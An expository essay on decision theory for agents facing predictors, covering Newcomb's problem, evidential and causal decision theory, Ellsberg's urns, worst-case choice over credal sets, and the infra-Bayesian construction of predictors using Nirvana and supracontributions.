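# Decision theory for agents facing predictors that may err about them

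## Predictors, choices and the ways a prediction can be wrong

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything about its situation. In most textbook problems, the unknown part does not depend on how the agent thinks. For example, a gambler's thoughts do not affect how a coin lands. Other problems contain a *predictor*, a part of the environment that forecasts the agent's behaviour and acts on the forecast. A lender who assesses a borrower is a predictor, and so is a computer program that runs a copy of another program before trading with it. What the agent gets then depends on its disposition as well as its act, and the standard theories of rational choice disagree about what it should do.

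Predictors also make mistakes. A prediction can fail by chance, at a rate the agent may or may not know, or it can concern circumstances that never arise, so nobody finds out whether it was right. Infra-Bayesian decision theory (IBDT) is an attempt to handle such cases in one framework. An agent that follows it considers a set of possible environments instead of a single probability distribution, judges each complete plan by its outcome in the worst environment in the set, and excludes environments that contain wrong predictions of its behaviour. Its closest relatives, updateless and functional decision theory, address the same puzzle, which is about sixty years old, but they keep ordinary probabilities and change what the agent takes itself to be choosing.

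### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960 but never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a clear one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast this choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was.

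| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let *q* be the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the forecast matches the choice, and suppose for now that it is the same for either choice. A one-boxer gets the million with probability *q*. A two-boxer always gets the thousand, and gets the million on top when the predictor errs, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. So the expected values are:

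- one box: *q* × 1,000,000
- both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000

One-boxing and two-boxing have equal expected value when 2,000,000 × *q* = 1,001,000, so the threshold for the predictor's accuracy *q* is 0.5005. Above that, one-boxing has the higher expected value. The threshold is close to 1/2 because the large prize is a thousand times the small one; with a small prize *r* and a large prize *R*, it is 1/2 + *r*/(2*R*). At 99% accuracy, the figure Kment uses in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the expected value is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

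Using a single *q*, though, assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about agents who one-box and agents who two-box. If its accuracy is *q*₁ for the first group and *q*₂ for the second, one-boxing has the higher expected value only if *q*₁ + *q*₂ is greater than 1.001. Suppose 99% of people one-box and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. Its forecasts are 99% correct overall, but *q*₁ is 1 and *q*₂ is 0. Every opaque box is full, so the agent should obviously take both boxes. A good track record matters here only if the predictor can tell the two kinds of agent apart.

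The case for two-boxing does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. If it is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in each column of the table, so it *dominates* one-boxing. Kment gives a related argument. An agent who could see into the opaque box would take both boxes whatever it saw, and it seems odd not to defer to a better-informed version of oneself.

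People tend to find one of these arguments obvious. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) quotes Nozick's remark that "these people seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", and that many on each side think the other half silly. Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said he would take only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

### What each theory holds fixed

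The two arguments correspond to two general theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability conditional on the act and adding the results. EDT holds the statistical link between choice and forecast fixed across the options, so the probability of a full box is *q* for a one-boxer and 1 − *q* for a two-boxer. These probabilities yield the formulas above.

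Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks an act by the expected value of its effects. It holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence, including the contents of the box. If the agent thinks the box is full with probability *p*, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every *p*, and this difference does not depend on *q*.

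Wolpert and Benford express the same contrast in terms of joint probability distributions. The one-boxer treats the probability of each forecast given each choice as fixed and sets only the probability of the choice. The two-boxer treats choice and forecast as independent, so their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. These assumptions are incompatible whenever the predictor has any skill, and Wolpert and Benford argue that Newcomb's story doesn't specify which holds. They conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant. It does seem irrelevant to whether the conflict exists, but under the one-boxer's assumption it still determines which choice is better, as their own formulas require.

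One-boxers point out that they leave richer on average. Causalists generally reply that the situation rewards irrationality, as Weirich (2015) explains in a review of Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a book-length defence of EDT. Causalists also concede that an agent who foresees the problem *before* the forecast may rationally turn itself into a one-boxer, if it can. The dominance principle does not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about when it applies. Both restrict it to states of the world that are independent of the options, but Ahmed requires evidential independence, which the box's contents lack, while causalists require only causal independence, which the contents have.

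EDT also has a technical weakness, because a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero. An agent certain that it will one-box therefore cannot calculate the expected utility of two-boxing. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) avoids this by assuming that the agent never becomes fully certain of its own decision.

### Whether a perfect predictor is a special case

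Neither EDT nor CDT supports taking both boxes when the predictor is right 99% of the time but only one when it cannot be wrong, though many people are drawn to this mixed view. Under EDT the advantage of one-boxing is 2,000,000 × *q* − 1,001,000, which rises smoothly from $979,000 at 99% to $999,000 at 100%. Under CDT one-boxing is $1,000 worse at every level of accuracy.

Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that the mixed view is irrational and comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. He calls a predictor infallible if it is certain that its prediction is *actually* correct, which is a weaker condition than that it could not have been wrong under any circumstances. The paper's references include Maurice Allais's 1953 work on choice under risk, so the illusion is presumably the excessive weight people give to certainty. In Allais's best-known example, many people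 prefer a sure million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. When the 89% chance of a million that both options share is removed, many of the same people switch to the gamble. No assignment of values to the prizes makes both choices maximise expected value. If this is the right comparison, the step from 99% to 100% accuracy seems so important only because it removes the remaining doubt.

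Ahmed takes the lesson to support one-boxing whenever the predictor is highly accurate. A causalist can accept the premise but favour two-boxing because, as Weirich notes, one-boxing gives up a guaranteed thousand even when the predictor never errs.

The main reply is that it matters why the predictor is right. Ahmed himself supplied the key example, in which an agent raises an arm or keeps it down as a bet on the past. The bet is on whether yesterday's state of the world and the laws of nature together necessitate keeping the arm down. Raising it wins $10 if they do and loses $1 if they don't. Keeping it down wins $1 if they do and loses $10 if they don't. Raising the arm is $9 better in either case, and the agent cannot influence the past, so under CDT it raises the arm. But an agent that is certain of determinism knows that it cannot win the $10, because it cannot raise the arm if the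 past and the laws necessitate keeping it down. It therefore knows that anyone who raises an arm loses $1 and anyone who keeps it down wins $1.

Kment agrees that the arm should stay down and builds a theory around the case. The agent should assess its options by EDT on the assumption that facts outside its influence determine its act, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't. The overall value of an option is a weighted average of the two assessments, with weights that reflect the agent's beliefs about whether its act is predetermined. The prizes in Newcomb's problem make this average strongly favor one-boxing. Suppose that the evidential assessment has the same weight *w* for both options and that accuracy is 99% either way. One-boxing then has the higher value whenever *w* exceeds 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%. Kment's account therefore supports two-boxing much less than one might expect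 from a hybrid theory, at least for agents who take determinism at all seriously.

I think this reply misses Ahmed's target. A predictor could be right every time even if nothing in the past determined the choice, and a perfect record of that kind has no special importance in Kment's theory. The reply does establish that predetermination differs from mere accuracy, because predetermination makes some cells of the payoff table impossible.

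Every way for causalists to handle those cells has a serious drawback. *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* lists three responses. The agent can always assume, against its evidence, that its choice is not predetermined. It can give up the reasoning that supports two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. Or it can let impossible outcomes count towards expected value, which leads back to the wrong answer in the bet on the past. A later proposal, Selective Causal Decision Theory, is meant to give the right answers in Ahmed's cases and still recommend taking both boxes every time, but Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it always recommends two-boxing.

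### Forecasts of acts and forecasts of policies

So far the agent has made a single choice without observing anything first. If it can observe something before acting, a predictor may forecast its whole *policy*, which assigns an act to every sequence of observations the agent might make. With two possible observations and two acts, there are four policies, and the agent carries out only the part of its policy that applies to what it observes.

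The difference matters in the following variant. A light comes on before the choice, red or green with equal probability. When it is red, the opaque box contains the million if and only if the predictor forecast that the agent would one-box under *green*. When it is green, the contents depend in the same way on the forecast for red. Suppose the predictor is perfect. An agent that one-boxes under both lights always gets $1,000,000. One that two-boxes under both always gets $1,000. One that one-boxes under only one light gets $1,001,000 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $500,500.

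The best policy is therefore to one-box under both red and green. But an agent that sees red and considers only its present act has no reason to follow that policy. Its act under red doesn't affect what is in this box, and it gives no evidence about the contents if the agent's choice under red tells it nothing about its choice under green. Taking both boxes then seems to gain the agent an extra $1,000. The same reasoning applies under green, so an agent that chooses act by act ends up with $1,000.

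A definition that covers such cases has to let outcomes depend on whole policies. Suppose an agent acts for a finite number of steps *H*, with a fixed set of possible acts and a fixed set of possible observations. A *Newcombian problem* is a map ν that takes a policy π and the observations so far, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. It is paired with a loss function that assigns each complete history of acts and observations a number from 0 to 1, where lower is better for the agent. The next observation may depend on what π prescribes for histories that did not happen, whereas in an ordinary environment it depends only on what has happened. Together, π and ν determine a probability distribution over complete histories, and an optimal policy minimizes expected loss.

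In Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing before choosing, so a policy is just an act. Under the one-boxing policy, ν gives probability *q* to receiving $1,000,000 and 1 − *q* to receiving nothing. Under the two-boxing policy, it gives probability *q* to receiving $1,000 and 1 − *q* to receiving $1,001,000. If the loss is 1 minus the payoff divided by 1,001,000, then at 99% accuracy the expected loss is about 0.011 for one-boxing and 0.989 for two-boxing. In the two-light game, ν gives each light probability 1/2 under every policy, and the payout after red depends on what π prescribes under both green and red.

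This definition favors one-boxers because it evaluates each policy together with the forecast that the policy tends to produce. The optimal policy is therefore the one it would have been best to *have* when the predictor made its forecast. A causalist can agree that one-boxing is optimal in that sense and still deny that it is the rational act once the box is in place.

### Four kinds of error

Chance error at a known rate is the easiest kind to handle, because it is part of ν. A one-boxer facing a 99% accurate predictor will find an empty box one time in a hundred, and has no reason to revise its model of the problem when that happens. For the calculation, the agent needs only the separate error rates for each policy.

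Often the agent does not know the rate. If it has probabilities for the different values of *q*, a single play depends only on their average, since both expected values are linear in *q*. Equal credence in 0.4 and 0.9 gives 0.65, and one-boxing wins by $650,000 to $351,000. (An agent that knows only a range for *q*, with no probabilities inside it, has no such average to use.)

Hoang attributes this uncertainty to the predictor's data. In his version, the predictor uses its data to estimate the probability that the agent will one-box, then fills the opaque box with that probability. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if the average estimate when the agent one-boxes exceeds the average estimate when it two-boxes by more than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger (0.001 here). If the agent believes that the predictor knows no more about the decision than the agent does, this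 difference is zero and the agent should take both boxes. If it believes the predictor is nearly omniscient, it should take only the opaque box.

A forecast can also be wrong about a situation that never arises. Suppose the light in the two-light game is red, and the predictor was mistaken about what the agent would have done under green. The mistake changes the payout, but nothing the agent does under red can reveal it. Repeating the game helps because the light will eventually be green. Repetition may not help when the forecast itself can prevent the situation. For example, both boxes may be transparent, and the predictor may leave the second one empty if it expects the agent to take both on seeing it full. An agent that never sees the second box full can't show that the predictor was wrong, so a predictor with no recorded failures may still be mistaken about the agent's policy.

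The remaining kind of error lies in the agent's own hypotheses. Suppose an agent entertains the hypothesis that the predictor is perfect and has forecast two-boxing, and the agent then one-boxes. The hypothesis is false, because it contradicts what the agent did. But while the agent is still deciding, it has to evaluate one-boxing against every hypothesis it holds, including this one. It can enter $0 in that cell of the table, as the dominance argument does, and then two-boxing looks better. Or it can treat the combination as impossible and strike the cell out. With a perfect predictor, this second approach removes both mismatched cells, which leaves $1,000,000 for one box against $1,000 for two. If the predictor has a 1% error rate, the mismatched cells are real possibilities, and each keeps its 1% probability in the calculation.

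## Beliefs as sets of environments, and choice by the worst case

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which is a complete probabilistic description of its environment. It gives each hypothesis a weight, and these weights are its *prior*. As it makes observations, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them best. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is on the list with a weight above zero. This assumption usually fails when the environment contains a good predictor of the agent, and infra-Bayesian decision theory is largely a response to that failure.

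An *environment* is a rule μ that takes the agent's acts and observations so far, including its latest act, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. Unlike the map ν that defines a Newcombian problem, μ does not take the agent's policy as an input, but every policy still has an expected loss in every environment.

### Why an agent cannot describe its predictors exactly

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, gave two reasons why an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. The first is a paradox of self-reference, because an agent that hears a prediction of its own action can do the opposite. The second is that the agent has to calculate with all its hypotheses, so each one must take less computation than the agent itself does, and none can contain a complete model of the agent.

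The same limit applies to predictors. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay, gives the example of Omega, a predictor with a perfect model of an agent named Bob. If Bob also had a perfect model of Omega, it would include Omega's model of Bob, and Bob would then have a perfect model of himself. So Bob's list cannot contain the true environment. (A crude predictor escapes this argument. A lender who looks up one number in a credit file may be far simpler than the borrower, who can model the lender exactly.)

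A commenter on the essay objected that a learner can identify a hypothesis without being able to compute it. For example, suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair has a link, or the size of the largest group in which no pair does. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can find out which function it is by submitting a network of *n* points with every possible link. The answer will be *n* in the first case and 1 in the second. One participant in the discussion conceded the point but called such cases contrived, and thought it very unlikely that a list that people can write down and an agent can feasibly learn from will contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right, though it is a judgement of plausibility and not a theorem.

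Realizability matters because the main guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on it. If it holds and the agent keeps to the same policy, a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins ensures that the agent's forecasts of what it will observe converge to the true probabilities. If it fails, the forecasts may never settle. In the essay's example, an agent assumes it is watching a coin with a fixed unknown bias and starts out treating all biases as equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* flips, it gives the next head a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If heads and tails actually alternate, the forecast approaches 1/2, which is wrong but is the best approximation among the biases it considers.

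Suppose the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The rule gives heads a probability of exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads, just before a run of tails, and about 1/3 at the end of the long runs of tails, just before a run of heads. The forecast is on the wrong side of 1/2 for the first 5 flips of the run of 16, the first 11 of the run of 32 and the first 21 of the run of 64. More data never corrects the error, because none of the agent's hypotheses is close to the truth.

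### Ellsberg's urns and the worst-case rule

Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in 1961 that raises a different objection to the Bayesian picture. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives a version with two urns. Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn II holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball from each urn, and subjects say how much they would pay for each of four bets. The prices below illustrate the usual pattern.

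| Bet | Pays $100 if | Highest price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | the ball from urn I is red | $50 |
| B | the ball from urn I is black | $50 |
| C | the ball from urn II is red | $40 |
| D | the ball from urn II is black | $40 |

If value is linear in money, a Bayesian pays $100 times the probability of winning. The price of C then implies a probability of 0.4 for red from urn II, and the price of D implies 0.4 for black. These should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.8. The conflict does not depend on the prices or on how much the subject values money. Preferring A to C requires red to be more probable from urn I than from urn II, and preferring B to D requires the same of black, but no prior satisfies both requirements.

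A Bayesian can represent the difference between the urns in another way, by how the probability of red would respond to new evidence. A few draws with replacement would change that probability for urn II but not for urn I. But Hill (2018) notes in *Decision under Uncertainty*, a survey of this literature, that this difference does not affect the choice itself. A Bayesian who gives red a probability of 1/2 in both urns is indifferent between A and C, no matter how much better the evidence about urn I is.

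The alternative is to represent the belief about urn II by a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. A convex set contains every weighted mixture of its members, and a closed set contains its limit points. With only two colours, a credal set is an interval of probabilities for red, say from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent has *Knightian uncertainty*, meaning that it assigns no probabilities to the points in the interval. The worst-case rule values each bet by its lowest expected payoff over the set. Bets C and D are each worth $40, because the probability of red could be as low as 0.4, the worst case for C, or as high as 0.6, the worst case for D. For urn I the interval shrinks to the single point 0.5, so A and B are worth $50 each.

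Restricting beliefs to closed convex sets does not affect choices under this rule. The expected payoff of a mixture is an average of its components' expected payoffs, so it is never below the lowest of them. Adding mixtures or limit points to a set does not change any worst case.

The rule also applies to environments. Let *E* be a set of environments and *L*(π, μ) the expected loss of policy π in environment μ. For each policy, the agent finds the maximum of *L*(π, μ) over all μ in *E*, and it chooses the policy with the smallest maximum. The least favourable environment can differ between policies, just as the least favourable urn differs for C and D.

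### Why the members of a set carry no weights

A Bayesian agent could put weights on the distributions in the set, but their weighted average is just another probability distribution. With equal weight on 0.4 and 0.6, for example, red from urn II gets a probability of 0.5, bet C is worth $50, and the agent treats the two urns the same.

Averaging does more damage when the set describes a complicated world. Suppose the agent observes an endless sequence of bits and considers the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0. The hypothesis doesn't constrain the odd-numbered bits, so the corresponding set contains every distribution that gives probability 1 to zeros in the even places. Any weighting of the set also produces definite forecasts for the odd bits. The agent can only use weightings that it can compute, so it is in effect certain that the odd bits follow a computable pattern of probabilities.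 Kosoy told Filan that Bayesian agents therefore have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". If the agent leaves the set unweighted, the hypothesis can be true even when the odd bits come from a process much more complex than the agent, or from one that no computer could reproduce.

A hypothesis of this kind is a claim that the environment has a certain property. It can be true of a world that the agent cannot describe, which a complete description cannot be. This suits predictors. An agent can suppose that the contents of a box follow from a forecast without saying how the predictor arrives at the forecast, or what it is. (The set then includes environments in which the forecast is wrong. The theory excludes them with an imaginary maximal reward, known as Nirvana.)

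An infra-Bayesian agent can still use weights between hypotheses. It can hold several sets, each with a prior weight, and value a policy by taking the worst case inside each set and averaging the results by weight. Suppose it gives weight 0.7 to the claim that the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, and weight 0.3 to the uninformative claim that it is between 0 and 1. In the worst case, bet C is worth $40 under the first claim and nothing under the second, so its value is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = $28. The agent can also merge the two sets into one by taking every pair of members, one from each set, and averaging each pair with the same weights. The merged interval runs from 0.28 to 0.72, and the worst case for C is again $28.

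### From economics to infra-Bayesianism

These ideas originated outside the study of predictors. In philosophy, Isaac Levi defended sets of probabilities as a representation of belief, and in statistics, Peter Walley developed them under the name of imprecise probability. Economists mostly took up the worst-case rule from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in a journal in 1989.

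In the published version, Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on preferences. Ordinary expected utility requires *independence*: if an agent prefers *f* to *g*, it must prefer a mixture of *f* and any third option *h* to the same mixture of *g* and *h*. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when *h* gives the same result in every state of the world. Ellsberg's bets show why the restriction matters. An agent that values C and D at $40 each prefers an even mixture of the two, which amounts to $50 whatever the colour. Full independence would require it to be indifferent between the mixture and D. The mixture is worth more because the uncertainties in C and D cancel, which cannot happen when a bet is mixed with a constant.

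They add *uncertainty aversion*, which says that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and monotonicity, these conditions hold if and only if there are a utility function and a closed convex set of probabilities such that the agent ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the set. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all options. The theorem describes a worst-case agent's preferences. It gives a reason to be such an agent only to people who already find uncertainty aversion reasonable.

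Kosoy came to the idea from learning theory, and told Filan that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she started. She had written scattered posts about "incomplete models", and Appel, who writes as Diffractor, offered to turn them into one short post. The existing mathematics did not work, and five months later, in August 2020, Appel and Kosoy presented a replacement in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Their replacement added a connection between the economists' rule and reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards.

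The sequence set three requirements for the new theory. Updating on an observation must not make the agent abandon its plan, which plain credal sets cannot ensure. The theory must be able to express problems in which the environment responds to the agent's policy. It must also treat two sets of environments as the same hypothesis if no policy can tell them apart. Suppose, for example, that there are two acts and two outcomes, X and Y. In one environment the first act leads to X and the second to Y, and in another the first leads to Y and the second to X. Adding a third environment in which both acts lead to X changes nothing, because X was already possible after either act. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore treat the map from each policy to the set of distributions it might produce as more fundamental than the set of environments.

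### What the worst case guarantees

The main argument for the rule is that it limits the agent's expected loss. Let *V* be the largest loss that the chosen policy can incur in any environment in *E*. If the true environment is in *E*, the agent's expected loss is at most *V*, and no other policy guarantees a lower limit. The agent needs to know only that the environment has the property that *E* expresses. Choosing by the best case or by an average gives no such guarantee. A policy can have a low average loss because it does well in environments other than the true one.

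Kosoy's thesis gives an example with traffic lights. Residents of a neighbourhood drive to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The total number of leisure trips and the traffic on the third road are both steady, so the city can learn them. But the split between beach and cinema changes with the weather, the films and perhaps the lights.

Suppose there are 1,000 leisure trips and 500 trips on the crossing road, and each set of lights has a 60-second cycle. Under Kosoy's formula for waiting times, equal green and red periods delay drivers by 15,000 seconds in total, however the leisure trips divide between the beach and the cinema. If the city instead gives beach traffic 40 seconds of green and cinema traffic 20, the total is about 11,700 seconds when everyone goes to the beach and 21,700 when everyone goes to the cinema. A planner who is 90% sure that everyone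 will go to the beach would give beach traffic the longer green. Of these two settings, the worst-case rule selects the even one, which limits the total delay to 15,000 seconds and relies only on facts the city can learn.

The value of such a guarantee depends on the properties available. A very narrow set of environments would give a strong guarantee but probably excludes the true environment, which the set of all environments contains without guaranteeing anything useful. Infra-Bayesianism therefore assumes that the world has properties simple enough to learn and informative enough to exploit. This assumption is open to doubt, and if only extremely detailed properties are of much use, an infra-Bayesian agent has much the same problem as a Bayesian one. For agents that learn over many rounds, the argument for the rule relies on regret bounds, which limit how far the agent falls short of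 what it could have guaranteed if it had known the property from the start.

### The charge of pessimism

People often object that the worst-case rule is absurdly cautious. In Hill's example, an agent knows nothing about an urn, so it lets the probability of drawing black range from 0 to 1. It therefore values a $100 bet on black at $0. It would rather make the same bet on an urn it knows to contain 1 black ball and 99 white ones, because that bet is worth $1.

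One reply is that the agent need not use such a wide set. A Bayesian who assigns 1/2 to black also goes beyond the evidence, so a worst-case agent may start with the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, which makes the bet worth $40. But Hill cites a result by Ghirardato and Marinacci that, between two worst-case agents with the same utility function, one is more averse to uncertainty exactly when its set contains the other's. A narrow interval may therefore reflect better information or a greater tolerance for uncertainty, and the agent's choices don't reveal which. Bayesian theory keeps beliefs and values apart, which is useful when, say, climate scientists supply the facts and the public supplies the values. Losing that separation seems to me a real drawback of the worst-case rule.

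Infra-Bayesians have a better reply, because their agents hold many hypotheses at once. Suppose the agent gives 90% of its weight to the empty claim about the urn and 10% to the claim that black has a probability of at least 0.3. The bet on black is now worth 0.1 × 30 = $3, which beats the urn with one black ball. If the game repeats, the agent can also occasionally bet on the unknown urn and stop if it keeps losing. A hypothesis under which every policy does equally badly doesn't affect the agent's choice, because it adds the same amount to the value of each policy.

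These replies only partly answer the objection. Within a single hypothesis, the agent still acts as if an opponent controlled the unexplained parts of the world, so it will turn down good bets when there is no opponent. Kosoy describes the opponent as only a mathematical way to represent caution about uncertainty the agent cannot quantify. Without a real opponent, the agent will usually do better than its guarantee, but perhaps worse than a bolder agent would.

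Other rules for credal sets are less cautious. The Hurwicz criterion takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, bet C is worth 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 = $45. This rule can also accommodate Hill's report that people tend to bet on the unknown urn when the urns hold ten colours instead of two. But $45 is not a guaranteed minimum, since the expected payoff may be only $40. The unanimity rule, which Walley and the economist Truman Bewley defended, prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set. It leaves A and C unranked. Levi's rule permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set, so it permits both. An agent that has to settle on one policy therefore needs a further rule to choose between them.

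### Whether rationality requires sharp probabilities

Some critics reject every rule of this kind. Hill names Hammond, Elga, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who argue that departing from Bayesian theory leads to bad results when choices come in sequence. Much of the dispute concerns Savage's *sure-thing principle*, under which a preference between two options must not depend on what they pay in states where they pay the same. Bets A and C both pay if the two balls are red, and neither pays if both are black. If these shared payoffs are reversed, so that both bets pay on two blacks and neither pays on two reds, bet A becomes bet D and bet C becomes bet B. The principle requires anyone who prefers A to C to prefer D to B, but Ellsberg's subjects prefer A to C and B to D.

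The trouble with sequences appears, for example, when a seller offers C for $45 and then D for $45. An agent with the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 that judges each bet by itself values each at $40 and refuses both. But the two bets together cost $90 and always pay $100, so the agent has turned down a certain $10, which a Bayesian would never do.

A worst-case agent can avoid the mistake by applying the rule to whole policies. The policy of buying both bets gains $10 under every distribution in the set, while refusing both gains nothing. Infra-Bayesianism applies the rule this way, so it needs a way of updating that keeps the agent to its policy halfway through. In a more general answer, which Hill also reports, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler say that even if non-Bayesian theories do worse with sequences of choices, their better treatment of evidence may outweigh this.

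An agent with sharp probabilities can also lose money when a predictor is involved. In the introductory essay's example, there are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega chooses which question to ask Bob, who may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob has a single probability distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, and he assumes that his bets affect neither. Whatever the distribution is, it gives at least one answer to the question he hears a probability of 1/2 or more, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting on that answer, and he bets.

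But Omega knows the answers and can predict Bob's bets. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and in every other case Omega can ask one that he gets wrong. His average result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. An agent named Ingrid, whose credal set allows Omega to choose the question in any way, finds the same worst case for every pair of bets and declines. She assumes that Omega can predict her bets completely. If she could flip a coin that Omega cannot predict, she would be right half the time whichever question it asked, and betting would gain her 5 cents on average.

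The example does not prove that a Bayesian must lose. Bob could drop the assumption that his bets don't affect which question he hears, and model Omega's choice as depending on his policy. He would then decline too, and his probabilities would still be sharp. But he would have to specify how Omega responds to each policy, whereas Ingrid only needs to leave Omega's choice open.

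## How a predictor is written into a set of environments

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and describes it with the most obvious set of environments, one where the opaque box is full and one where it is empty, whatever the agent's policy. The worst-case rule can be pictured as a game against an *adversary*, an imagined opponent who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst environment in the set for that policy. Here the adversary always picks the environment where the box is empty. One-boxing is then worth $0 and two-boxing $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes. The real predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

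Adding mixtures to the set doesn't help. If an environment fills the box with probability *p*, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and the adversary sets *p* to 0. The set doesn't link the agent's policy to the contents of the box, and such a link is awkward to add because an environment, unlike a Newcombian problem ν, does not take the policy as an input. In 2020, Appel and Kosoy proposed a way to turn ν into a set of ordinary environments that has much the same effect.

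### One environment for each forecast

The construction makes one copy of ν for each policy the agent could follow, and fixes that policy in the place where ν would use the agent's own. Whatever the agent does, the copy produces observations as if the predictor had forecast the fixed policy, so it is an ordinary environment. Newcomb's problem gives two copies, which so far are the same two environments as before. The box is full in the copy for the one-boxing forecast and empty in the copy for the two-boxing forecast.

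The agent then needs a rule for departures from the forecast. If it ever does something that the fixed policy does not prescribe, the history ends in *Nirvana*, an imaginary outcome with the largest possible reward. The payoffs become:

| | Fixed forecast: one box | Fixed forecast: both boxes | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

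The adversary minimizes the agent's reward, so it avoids Nirvana by picking the environment whose forecast is correct. One-boxing is now worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. The set imitates a predictor because the adversary's choice of environment depends on the agent's policy, even though no single environment in the set does.

The reward for departing from the forecast has to be large enough to deter the adversary. If it were only $500, the adversary would forecast wrongly whatever the agent did, and both policies would be worth $500. The agent also has to apply the worst-case rule, under which it never counts on the predictor being wrong, without assigning probabilities to the forecasts. If it assigned them, it would give each act some chance of leading to Nirvana, and would rank its acts partly by how likely they were to surprise the predictor.

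Randomising also causes a problem if Nirvana has infinite reward. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between one box and two departs from either forecast half the time, so its expected reward is infinite in both environments, and tossing a coin looks better than one-boxing. Appel and Kosoy therefore allow only deterministic policies. An agent that wants to randomise must consult a random-number generator, which they treat as part of the environment. This restriction seems sensible anyway, since a generator may be biased and a good enough predictor may be able to predict its output.

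A predictor with a known error rate needs no additional formalism. At 99% accuracy, the box is full with probability 0.99 in the copy of ν for one-boxing and with probability 0.01 in the copy for two-boxing. A one-boxer who finds an empty box does not go to Nirvana, because that event already has a 1% chance under ν. The agent goes to Nirvana only if it departs from the policy fixed in the copy. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same values as under EDT. With a fallible predictor, the fixed policy therefore represents what the agent does, and the predictor's forecast is a chance event inside the environment. If the agent went to Nirvana whenever the predictor erred, the model would leave out the one-boxer's risk of finding the box empty.

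### Letting the probability vanish

A 2025 version of the theory doesn't use Nirvana. When the agent departs from the forecast, the probability of that history disappears, which requires something more general than a probability distribution.

A *contribution* on a finite set of outcomes gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers add up to at most 1. For example, a contribution might give 0.6 to a full box and 0.3 to an empty one. The missing 0.1 stands for the probability of a contradiction. One contribution is smaller than another if it gives at least one outcome a smaller number and none a larger one.

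A *supracontribution* is a closed convex set of contributions that includes the one giving 0 to every outcome and, for each of its members, all smaller contributions. To find the expected loss for one contribution, the agent multiplies each outcome's loss by the number the contribution gives that outcome and adds the results. The expected loss for the set is the largest expected loss of any of its members. Losses are never negative, so a smaller contribution never has a higher expected loss. Adding all the smaller contributions to any credal set therefore turns it into a supracontribution without changing its expected loss.

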